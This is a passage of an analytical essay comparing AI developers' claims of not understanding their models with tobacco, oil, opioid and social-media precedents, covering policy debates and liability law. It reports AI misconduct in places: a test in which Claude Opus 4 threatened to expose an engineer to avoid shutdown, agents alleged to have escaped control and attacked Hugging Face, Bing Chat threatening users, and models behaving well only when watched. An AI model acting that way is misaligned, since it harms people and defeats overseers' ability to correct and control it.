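The full simulations, which also vary how scientists share results and how much better B is, show the same pattern. Under many settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the policymakers become almost sure of the opposite, even though every result they have seen is real. Part of the effect arises because a policymaker may hear of the same experiment from both the scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the results were qualitatively similar.

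They call this strategy selective sharing and compare it with biased production, in which the propagandist pays for experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. Biased production works best with tiny studies. Suppose the propagandist can pay for 1,000 trials of B. One big study would almost certainly find that B is better, leaving nothing to publish. But 1,000 studies of a single trial each would produce about 450 failures, and if only those were published, B would seem never to work. Selective sharing is still often more effective, especially when the problem is hard and many scientists are working on it. It costs little, and the results come from people with no tie to the industry. Extra scientists can even make things worse, because they produce more results that are misleading by chance, which the propagandist can share, while policymakers still listen to the same few people.

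This can also happen unintentionally. In another version, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still approach the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported every result.

The model's policymakers update correctly on each result but never consider that someone may have chosen which results to send them. Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who assumes the worst about anything withheld, would be much harder to fool, provided the buyer knew that something was missing. The model also can't prove that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation. Weatherall and colleagues base that claim on both the model and the historical record.

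Campaigners as well as companies can act as propagandists. Test results for AI systems are often noisy, and researchers publish many of them, so a developer could mislead a legislature without saying anything false by circulating only the real experiments in which interpretability methods worked. A campaigner could do the same by circulating only those in which the methods failed.

### Oil, opioids and social media

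Exxon's record on climate change resembles the tobacco case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, and on average they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Yet in 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement headlined "Unsettled Science". An earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), found that about 80% of the internal documents that took a position accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's newspaper advertorials did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

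Exxon's scientists, by contrast, published much of their work in journals, and in 83% of those papers they accepted that humans were causing warming. The company denies that it misled the public, but its case shows that a firm can publish its research and still tell a larger audience something else.

The makers of opioid painkillers benefited from the opposite error, claiming too much knowledge. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that, among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, there were four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. The letter gave no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) traced 608 later publications that cited it. Of these, 439 (72%) used it as evidence that addiction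 was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Citations rose after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. In 2007 its manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

The counts cover medical authors, most of whom probably repeated the claim in good faith. That makes the letter a useful warning for AI. It reported a true result from one setting, and other people applied it to a very different one. A developer does the same if it tests a model on short questions and then tells customers the model is safe to run unsupervised for a week.

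Of the companies discussed in this section, social media companies are the most closely related to AI developers, and some belong to the same corporate groups. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filings, in a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies had done. The filings also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

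If that account is right, Meta halted the research to avoid learning more, and later told Congress it knew less than it did. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The filings are also one side's selection from a much larger set of documents, and the simulation shows why readers should be wary of such selections.

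In the tobacco and Exxon cases, people inside the company knew one thing, the company told the public another, and documents later proved both. The allegations against Meta follow the same pattern but are still in dispute. The opioid letter fits less well, because anyone who read the letter could see that it was being misused. Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, said in 1953 that nobody had proved that smoking contributes to lung cancer. An honest but uncertain executive might have said the same, so the documents were indispensable in the tobacco case.

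For the same reason, these cases can't show how often industries misrepresent what they know. Historians write books about companies whose files turned out to be damning, but nobody has counted the companies that honestly said they didn't know yet.

### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding universities can help technology companies, as it helped cigarette makers, to look responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions and find friendly experts. They say the funding in both industries grew when public opinion soured and the threat of legislation increased. They liken the Frank Statement to Mark Zuckerberg's opening remarks to Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which he promised that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections.

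To measure how common industry funding was, they searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors gave too little information to classify. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible shares, which assume that none or all of those professors had received such money.

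| Professors | Funded, among those with known sources | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% to 73% |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% to 74% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% to 71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and graduate funding, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial tie. This 97% is their most striking figure but their weakest evidence of influence, because a summer internship long ago counts as much as a current grant. The table also provides no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers, who received money at the same rate as other AI professors. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT was released and before most of today's large AI companies had much money to give.

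Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding distorts research whether or not companies intend it to, since people who need grants drift towards questions that funders like. They don't accuse the companies of trying to corrupt anyone, because they cannot prove intent. They know what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation exposed it. They have some direct evidence of pressure inside companies, such as leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also note that Google itself has argued that funding can distort research, when it questioned a watchdog group's work because a rival, Oracle, had paid for it.

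A funder can bias the evidence without asking for a particular answer. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His results were correct, and they gave the industry something other than cigarettes to blame. An AI company could similarly fund sound work on problems that its products handle well and leave the awkward questions to others. Readers could not detect this from a list of grants unless they also knew which proposals the company had turned down.

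### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms it addressed. Around the same time, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted governments to hold off on new kinds of rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A year earlier, his firm had told British legislators that the industry had solved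 the "black box" problem.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such demands can help delay action, whatever the speaker intends. They print three similar-sounding quotations side by side and invite the reader to guess the source of each: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter to Newsom. But this resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because "we don't have enough evidence to act" is true in some debates and false in others. The Surgeon General's report was already a year old when the doctor testified, whereas in 2024 no report with comparable backing existed on the catastrophic harms that the California bill was meant to prevent.

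Their better argument is that the available evidence can be skewed. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Harms that are easy to measure also get studied first, so researchers know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. And a good safety record can mislead when the danger is rare. Engineers neglected warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger* partly because nine launches had gone well. A government that waits for evidence under these conditions gives the companies that hold it a reason not to disclose it.

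Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the EU had adopted 14 of them at least in part by February 2025, and Britain and the United States had adopted one each.

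Polinsky and Shavell's objection to disclosure rules applies here, since a company that must publish its results may decide not to test. The list largely avoids this problem by requiring developers to carry out risk assessments as well as report them. Casper and colleagues add that without such a duty, companies have a strong reason to leave dangers unrecorded, and they quote a legal guide's warning about how an engineer's email about a design flaw could later hurt a firm in court. However, they may underestimate the cost. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" for a registration rule, which is plausible, but requiring every developer to commission an outside risk assessment would cost far more.

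They also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing that five of the article's 17 authors had industry positions. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected personal views, but the note did not name the companies. The article should have listed these positions, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong, and the criticism doesn't concern the other 12 authors.

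The two groups are closer on policy than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" measures, which are mostly what Casper and colleagues call substantive. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. In a 2025 *Science* paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues wrote that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. The groups still disagree about how much a government should compel while it is still learning. Someone might argue for compelling less in order to delay regulation, or because they sincerely believe it is right.

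### Where the comparison with tobacco breaks down

To manufacture doubt, an industry needs a well-supported finding to attack. By the mid-1950s there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco industry worked to make it look weak. There is no such finding about the internal computations of large AI models. When a developer says it can't explain how its model reached an answer, independent researchers mostly agree. The tobacco comparison applies better to how models behave and how companies design them, because a company may have test results, incident logs and internal warnings that it would rather call inconclusive.

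AI's harms are also harder to trace than those of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy, and that many people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Honest disagreement about AI will therefore probably last longer than it did about cigarettes, and a company that deliberately prolongs it would be harder to identify.

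AI companies are better placed to control the evidence than cigarette makers were. The British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied smoking by following some 40,000 doctors without the industry's help, and cigarettes were widely sold. Anyone can likewise buy access to a commercial AI model and test its answers, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine its weights, training data or unreleased versions. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critics who need such access have to accept a conflict of interest to get it.

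The most visible difference is that AI developers publicize the dangers of their products, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of denial. No cigarette maker in 1954 published papers on the carcinogens in its smoke. In March of that year, a vice-president of Philip Morris said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product was harmful. The heads of leading AI companies say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, and the companies' researchers publish evidence that current models deceive and misbehave.

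Facing lawsuits from smokers, the tobacco companies eventually changed their story and began to argue that "everyone knew but no one had proof", as the Stanford historian Robert Proctor put it in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). By this argument, smokers with lung cancer had only themselves to blame because they had known the risk, and the companies had hidden nothing because there was no proof to hide. An AI developer could one day use a general warning about AI in much the same way, particularly if the warning was vague and the developer knew specifics about the danger.

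The public has no archive of AI companies' internal documents comparable in scale to the tobacco archive. When Abdalla and Abdalla wrote, no lawsuit had produced the documents they would have needed to judge the technology companies' intentions. Without such records, an outsider can compare a developer's public statements with one another and with independent tests, but seldom with what its staff believed at the time. The absence of an incriminating archive is only slight evidence that AI companies have been honest, because such archives appear late. Forty years passed between the tobacco executives' meeting at the Plaza Hotel and the arrival of Mr. Butts's box of internal documents. John Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but the files on his tobacco clients stayed closed to researchers until 1989.

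## Opacity as a defence in law

Lawsuits exposed what the tobacco companies knew, but they also give companies a reason to plead ignorance. The person who sues usually has to prove the case, so a question nobody can answer favours the defendant. How much this helps an AI company depends on the type of claim, and lawmakers in Europe and California have recently made the plea less useful.

### How not knowing helps a defendant

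Suppose a diagnostic system misses a stroke and the patient sues its maker for negligence. She has to prove that the maker was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. If nobody can explain why the system missed the stroke, she may be unable to prove either, and the maker would then win without having to show that its product was sound.

Negligence also depends on foreseeability. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution and

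$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Say a $1 million test would have prevented a $50 million loss. If the maker should have put the chance of that loss at 5%, the expected loss was $2.5 million and skipping the test was careless. If it could reasonably have put the chance at 1%, the expected loss was $500,000 and it was not. A maker that understates what it knew about a danger is in effect arguing for a lower $P$.

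Under strict product liability, a maker's liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful the maker was. But many legal systems excuse a maker if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. European lawyers call this the development-risk defence, and American lawyers call it the state-of-the-art defence.

These arguments are strongest when the opacity is inherent. But a maker that hid the answer, or chose never to run the test, can also plead ignorance. At first, a judge is in much the same position as a buyer who cannot tell an informed firm from an ignorant one, but the judge can order the firm to open its files.

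### The EU's new rules on defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. They must show that the product lacked the safety they had a right to expect and that this caused the damage, but they don't have to show that the maker was careless. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it.

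The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which should stop a developer from handing over billions of model weights without explanation. If the company does not comply with the order, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective.

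Article 10 also deals directly with opacity. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. A developer that tells the court that nobody can explain its model's computations therefore helps the claimant to establish those difficulties. The stroke patient would still need some evidence that the defect or causal link is likely, such as records of similar strokes that the system missed. The company may then rebut the presumption with test results or proof of another cause, but not by repeating that the system is hard to understand.

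Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence. To use it, a company must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What its own staff knew doesn't matter, so skipping an obvious test doesn't strengthen the defence. The clause also covers the time after release while the company still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. For a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, that could be the product's whole life.

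A defect in the directive's sense is a lack of safety. The natural reading is that discovering one means finding out that the product fails, whether or not anyone can explain the failure. If courts agree, the immaturity of interpretability research will not be enough for the defence, because ordinary testing can reveal many failures that nobody can explain. How much testing it takes depends on how rare the failure is. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss the problem is $(1-p)^n$, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs roughly

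$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests, which a developer can automate. One that occurs once in a billion cases takes three billion, and the developer would have a better argument that nobody could have found it beforehand. The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, and lawyers will probably fight over that assumption.

Whether companies are liable for undiscoverable defects may differ between countries, because Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that impose this liability. They may also introduce such laws for specific categories of products if the laws are proportionate and justified by the public interest.

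A developer can still gain some protection by choosing not to test its system, because a court can order it to disclose only the evidence it has. Polinsky and Shavell found this weakness in disclosure rules generally. The claimant could still rely on the presumption for complex cases. If a mandatory safety rule aimed at the danger at issue required the test, breaking that rule is itself a reason to presume a defect.

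The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help a saver who loses money because of an AI system's bad advice. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that October. In 2026 the dispute turned to whether to revive it. Supporters argue that victims outside the product rules still depend on national law, which may leave them to prove how a company's mistake led to a particular output. Opponents argue that companies would face a second layer of liability rules before anyone had seen how the first one worked.

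### "The AI did it" in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a more extreme version of this plea, that the AI system caused the harm by itself. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

Legislators were acting before any defendant was known to have won this way, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges. Its main example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

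Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on whether the harm was foreseeable. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer in California can't argue as a defence that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to act that way. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it leaves available the argument that most developers would prefer anyway.

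California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack also centres on foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the next paragraph it alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible if the company had to foresee only the type of harm. The owner of an escaped tiger can foresee that it might attack someone without knowing whom. On this view, a developer's statements that its models are unpredictable are evidence against it, and the complaint points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

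Taken alone, the argument that a general warning makes every later accident foreseeable would go too far, because developers would learn to stop giving warnings. The state's more specific allegations are stronger. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its models during experiments, used a test environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. A court can assess these claims about design choices and monitoring without knowing anything about the models' internal computations.

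The complaint also alleges secrecy. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The importance of this gap depends on what the undisclosed incidents were, and the state complains that OpenAI won't give it the details. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company's spokesman replies that the suit singles OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports. The first point could hurt OpenAI's defence as well as help it, because OpenAI could have anticipated a problem that every lab has identified.

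The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. In early December 2026 the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were unproven. The judge may have to decide whether AB 316 applies, since the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff is the people of California.

### What OpenAI said about a birthday and about song lyrics

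OpenAI has described what its models contain in two kinds of legal dispute, and at first sight the descriptions clash.

The first dispute concerns EU privacy law, which gives people the right to see the data that a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction was impossible, and had disclosed nothing about the data it processed or where it came from. noyb argued that technology must follow the law (Fortune, 2024).

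The second dispute is about copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German authors in response to simple requests. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI argued that its models do not store or copy specific data, but that their settings reflect what they have learned. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), but dismissed a claim about lyrics that ChatGPT had altered and wrongly attributed.

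OpenAI seems to have told one side that it could not get a piece of information out of its model, and the other that the model did not contain any particular piece of information. Each answer suited the company's position in that case.

In a third case, OpenAI used its copyright argument to explain a privacy problem. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises an inquiry by the federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones into the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not feasibly "untrain" a model to remove one person's details. It said this was because training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and the resulting model does not contain copies of what it learned from. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but a language model has no such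 row. As descriptions of a model's internal computations, the claim that it contains no copies and the claim that one person's details cannot feasibly be removed are consistent.

The Munich judges relied on ChatGPT's answers, rather than the model's weights, to decide whether it had stored song lyrics. The legal magazine JUVE Patent reported that OpenAI's training on the lyrics was undisputed, so the deciding question was whether the model had memorised them. PwC's *LG München* says the court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to the law firm CMS, it did not matter that the songs existed in the model only as probabilities spread across many parameters.

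A model's token probabilities can amount to a copy of a lyric. The model writes one token at a time, so its chance of reproducing the whole text is the product of each correct token's probability. If a lyric has 100 tokens and a model gives each correct one a probability of 0.5, it will produce the full lyric about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A model that gives each one 0.99 will do so about 37% of the time. Anyone who prompts that model a few times will probably get the whole lyric, even though no single weight contains a line of it.

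Keller, of the think tank Open Future, highlights the court's remark that the outputs come from training and memorisation, not from a "magical process". Other commentators think the court misunderstood the technology. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, calls the judgment an example of "law and technology talking past each other", and the legal blog TechnoLlama describes some of the reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing. The German law professor Förster (2026) says that at least some academic writers agree with the court.

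Whether memorisation counts as copying is a question for copyright lawyers, but whether the models stored the lyrics depends on what "store" means. OpenAI's general statement that its models store no specific data was right if storing means keeping a readable file. It was wrong for these lyrics if storing means being able to return the text on request, and OpenAI could have found that out by testing its own product. In the birthday case, the model did not reliably return the right date. A model can reproduce a famous song nearly word for word and still guess at a particular person's date of birth, so the statement made in each case can be true of the data at issue there without being true of all the data.

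The claim that correction is impossible deserves more suspicion. It is plausible for the model's weights, but users see the output of a whole product, and developers can change other parts of it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI could already put a person's verified details on a blocklist to keep them out of ChatGPT's answers. During the investigation, the company also developed a way to block single details about a public figure instead of everything about that person, and began using web searches to steer the model towards up-to-date information. Those measures seem to suit the case of a public figure with a wrong birthday. However, blocking a false date doesn't supply the right one, and the Office's overview doesn't date the new tools precisely enough to show whether OpenAI could readily have offered them in April 2024. OpenAI's answer to noyb's client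 understated what it could do if the tools were within reach then, and was at worst too pessimistic if it built them later.

Tracing data is also partly possible. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could check whether a person's name appeared in its training data, but often couldn't tell whether a passage about, say, a John Smith concerned the John Smith who was asking. This is a real obstacle, but it comes from messy data and common names, not from the opacity of neural networks.

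The Canadian findings also show that OpenAI had never assessed how accurate its models were about people in general, although it had tested their accuracy in subjects such as mathematics and history. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had failed in its duty of accountability, partly because it released ChatGPT without first establishing how accurate the chatbot's personal information was. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but it has since introduced evaluations that ask its models for facts and short biographies, which required no prior progress in interpretability.

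None of the European cases has reached a final decision. The Austrian authority sent the birthday complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment. The last entry in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, from January 2025, records only that the case had reached a complaint-handling unit. A second noyb complaint, for a user whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children, began in Norway and is also pending in Ireland. In the copyright case, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Canada's regulators have finished, but they reached different conclusions. The federal office considers its complaint conditionally resolved because OpenAI has promised further changes. Alberta and British Columbia found that the models depend on scraped data for which OpenAI does not have, and cannot obtain, valid consent.

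### When the reason is a trade secret

Trade secrecy is a different ground from opacity for refusing to answer. A company that invokes it admits that it has the information, so it cannot also claim that nobody has it. It can make the two claims about different facts, for instance that its list of training data is confidential and that its model's computations are unexplained, and a listener has to distinguish them.

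Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." This reasonably describes a trade secret, but it does not show how much harm a particular disclosure would do, and a summary of sources would reveal much less than the data itself.

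Claims of confidentiality sometimes turn out to be wrong. According to noyb's log of the birthday case, in July 2024 the Austrian authority barred noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI. Eleven days later, the authority confirmed that a supposedly confidential document was not confidential. noyb notes that it had already received the full text.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out how to handle claims that explaining an automated decision would reveal trade secrets. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, would not properly explain it. The Court of Justice held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's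 interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer gets to see. National law may not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. Similarly, under the EU directive on defective products, judges must consider trade secrets when they order disclosure but can protect them with confidentiality measures.

The Court of Justice also said that the company must explain, in terms the customer can follow, which personal data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. A lender can test whether a higher income would have changed a refusal by entering that income and running the system again, even if nobody can explain the computations behind either score. The ruling concerned credit scoring, and the right it interprets covers automated decisions about individuals, so it does not extend to everything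 a chatbot writes.

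## Why developers and campaigners stress how little is understood

Companies plead ignorance in court when sued, but the heads of AI companies also volunteer in essays and interviews that they do not understand their own products. Campaigners who want AI development halted say the same, and both groups can gain from saying it.

### What Amodei and Altman said

The best-known admission came in 2025, when Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He also wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts) in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.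 By that estimate, they had found at most about 3% of the model's features.

Amodei used the admission to call for other companies and universities to do more interpretability research, and for governments to make developers publish their safety practices. He also wants controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies gain a lead of a year or two and can use part of it to understand their models. He opposes compulsory interpretability tests for now, because it isn't clear what a law should require.

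Most of this would help Anthropic. The company already has a published safety policy, so a duty to publish one would require little extra work, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations. These interests are a reason to check how well the admission supports the policies, though they don't make it false. Its support for export controls is the weakest. A lead gives interpretability more time to develop only if the leading companies slow down, and in a footnote Amodei says he is "quite skeptical" that they could, even in democratic countries.

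Critics have long suspected that developers warn of AI's dangers to win favourable rules. When industry leaders signed a public warning in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* makes a similar charge and likens the companies to cigarette makers. However, it relies on inference rather than internal papers like those historians have from tobacco executives. It suggests that the chief executives probably made no secret pact and simply saw how well the story worked.

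A rule can favour large companies even if nobody intended it to. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half. Exempting small developers removes this advantage.

Altman made a narrower admission at a conference in Geneva on 30 May 2024. Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), quotes him as saying, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." The transcript is machine-made, but a news report, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works*, has the same quotation. His interviewer asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that we don't understand people's brains neuron by neuron either, and that the behaviour of these systems was "extremely well characterized".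 The same month, he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that he doubted whether understanding every artificial neuron was the right goal.

Altman's admission about the models' internal computations was correct, and it made the headline. His reassurance about their behaviour deserved more scrutiny because it overstated what OpenAI knew. Canadian regulators later found that the company had never assessed how accurate the models behind early versions of ChatGPT were about people in general.

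Altman and Amodei agree about the gap but draw different conclusions from it. Altman thinks developers can know enough about a model's behaviour to release it safely. Amodei thinks watching behaviour is an unreliable way to find deception, because a deceptive model may behave well while people are watching. He compares it to identifying terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

### Why mystery can sell

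In most industries, a company would ruin its sales by admitting that nobody knew why its product worked. Few people would buy a lift, for example, if the manufacturer couldn't explain why it stopped at the right floor. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) offers a reason why AI might be different. The title refers to a way of talking that presents AI systems as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to detect people's identities, emotions and character. People are impressed when a system works and nobody can explain why, though they would be put off if it failed in the same unexplained way.

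The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could in principle master everything by calculation. Neural networks work entirely by calculation, but even experts cannot fully explain their results, so people have started to talk of magic again.

Campolo and Crawford's most troubling example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford. They used a neural network to turn each face in a set of dating-site photographs into 4,096 scores, then fitted a statistical model that guessed from the scores whether the person was gay. The model was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. Wang and Kosinski struggled to explain the difference. They wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and pointed to a disputed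 theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that the study offered high accuracy in place of an explanation. Other explanations are easy to think of, since people choose and pose for their dating photographs.

Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk also protects a system's makers, who can ask "how could we have known?" when something goes wrong. Thomasen and Kellen (2025) take up this point in *Smoke & Mirrors*, describing appeals to magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. *Imposing AI* (2025) finds that companies also use magical imagery in software design to present AI as an all-purpose tool, without saying what it does not do.

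This evidence shows how people talk about AI and draw it, but it doesn't establish that customers pay more or regulators become more lenient as a result. The economic model of a radiologist who defers to an opaque system gives one reason to expect such an effect, but it is only theoretical.

Campolo and Crawford also play down a real gap in knowledge. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a reporter called one of its moves beautiful and its talents mysterious. Campolo and Crawford answer that AlphaGo had analysed a huge number of past games and was doing mathematical optimisation. That describes how the program learned but does not explain why it preferred that move.

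### What a company could disclose

The artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) makes a more recent version of the charge in *The Black Box Myth*. He starts with a safety test that Anthropic published in May 2025. The testers cast the model Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at an invented company. They gave it emails revealing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his wife. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to expose him.

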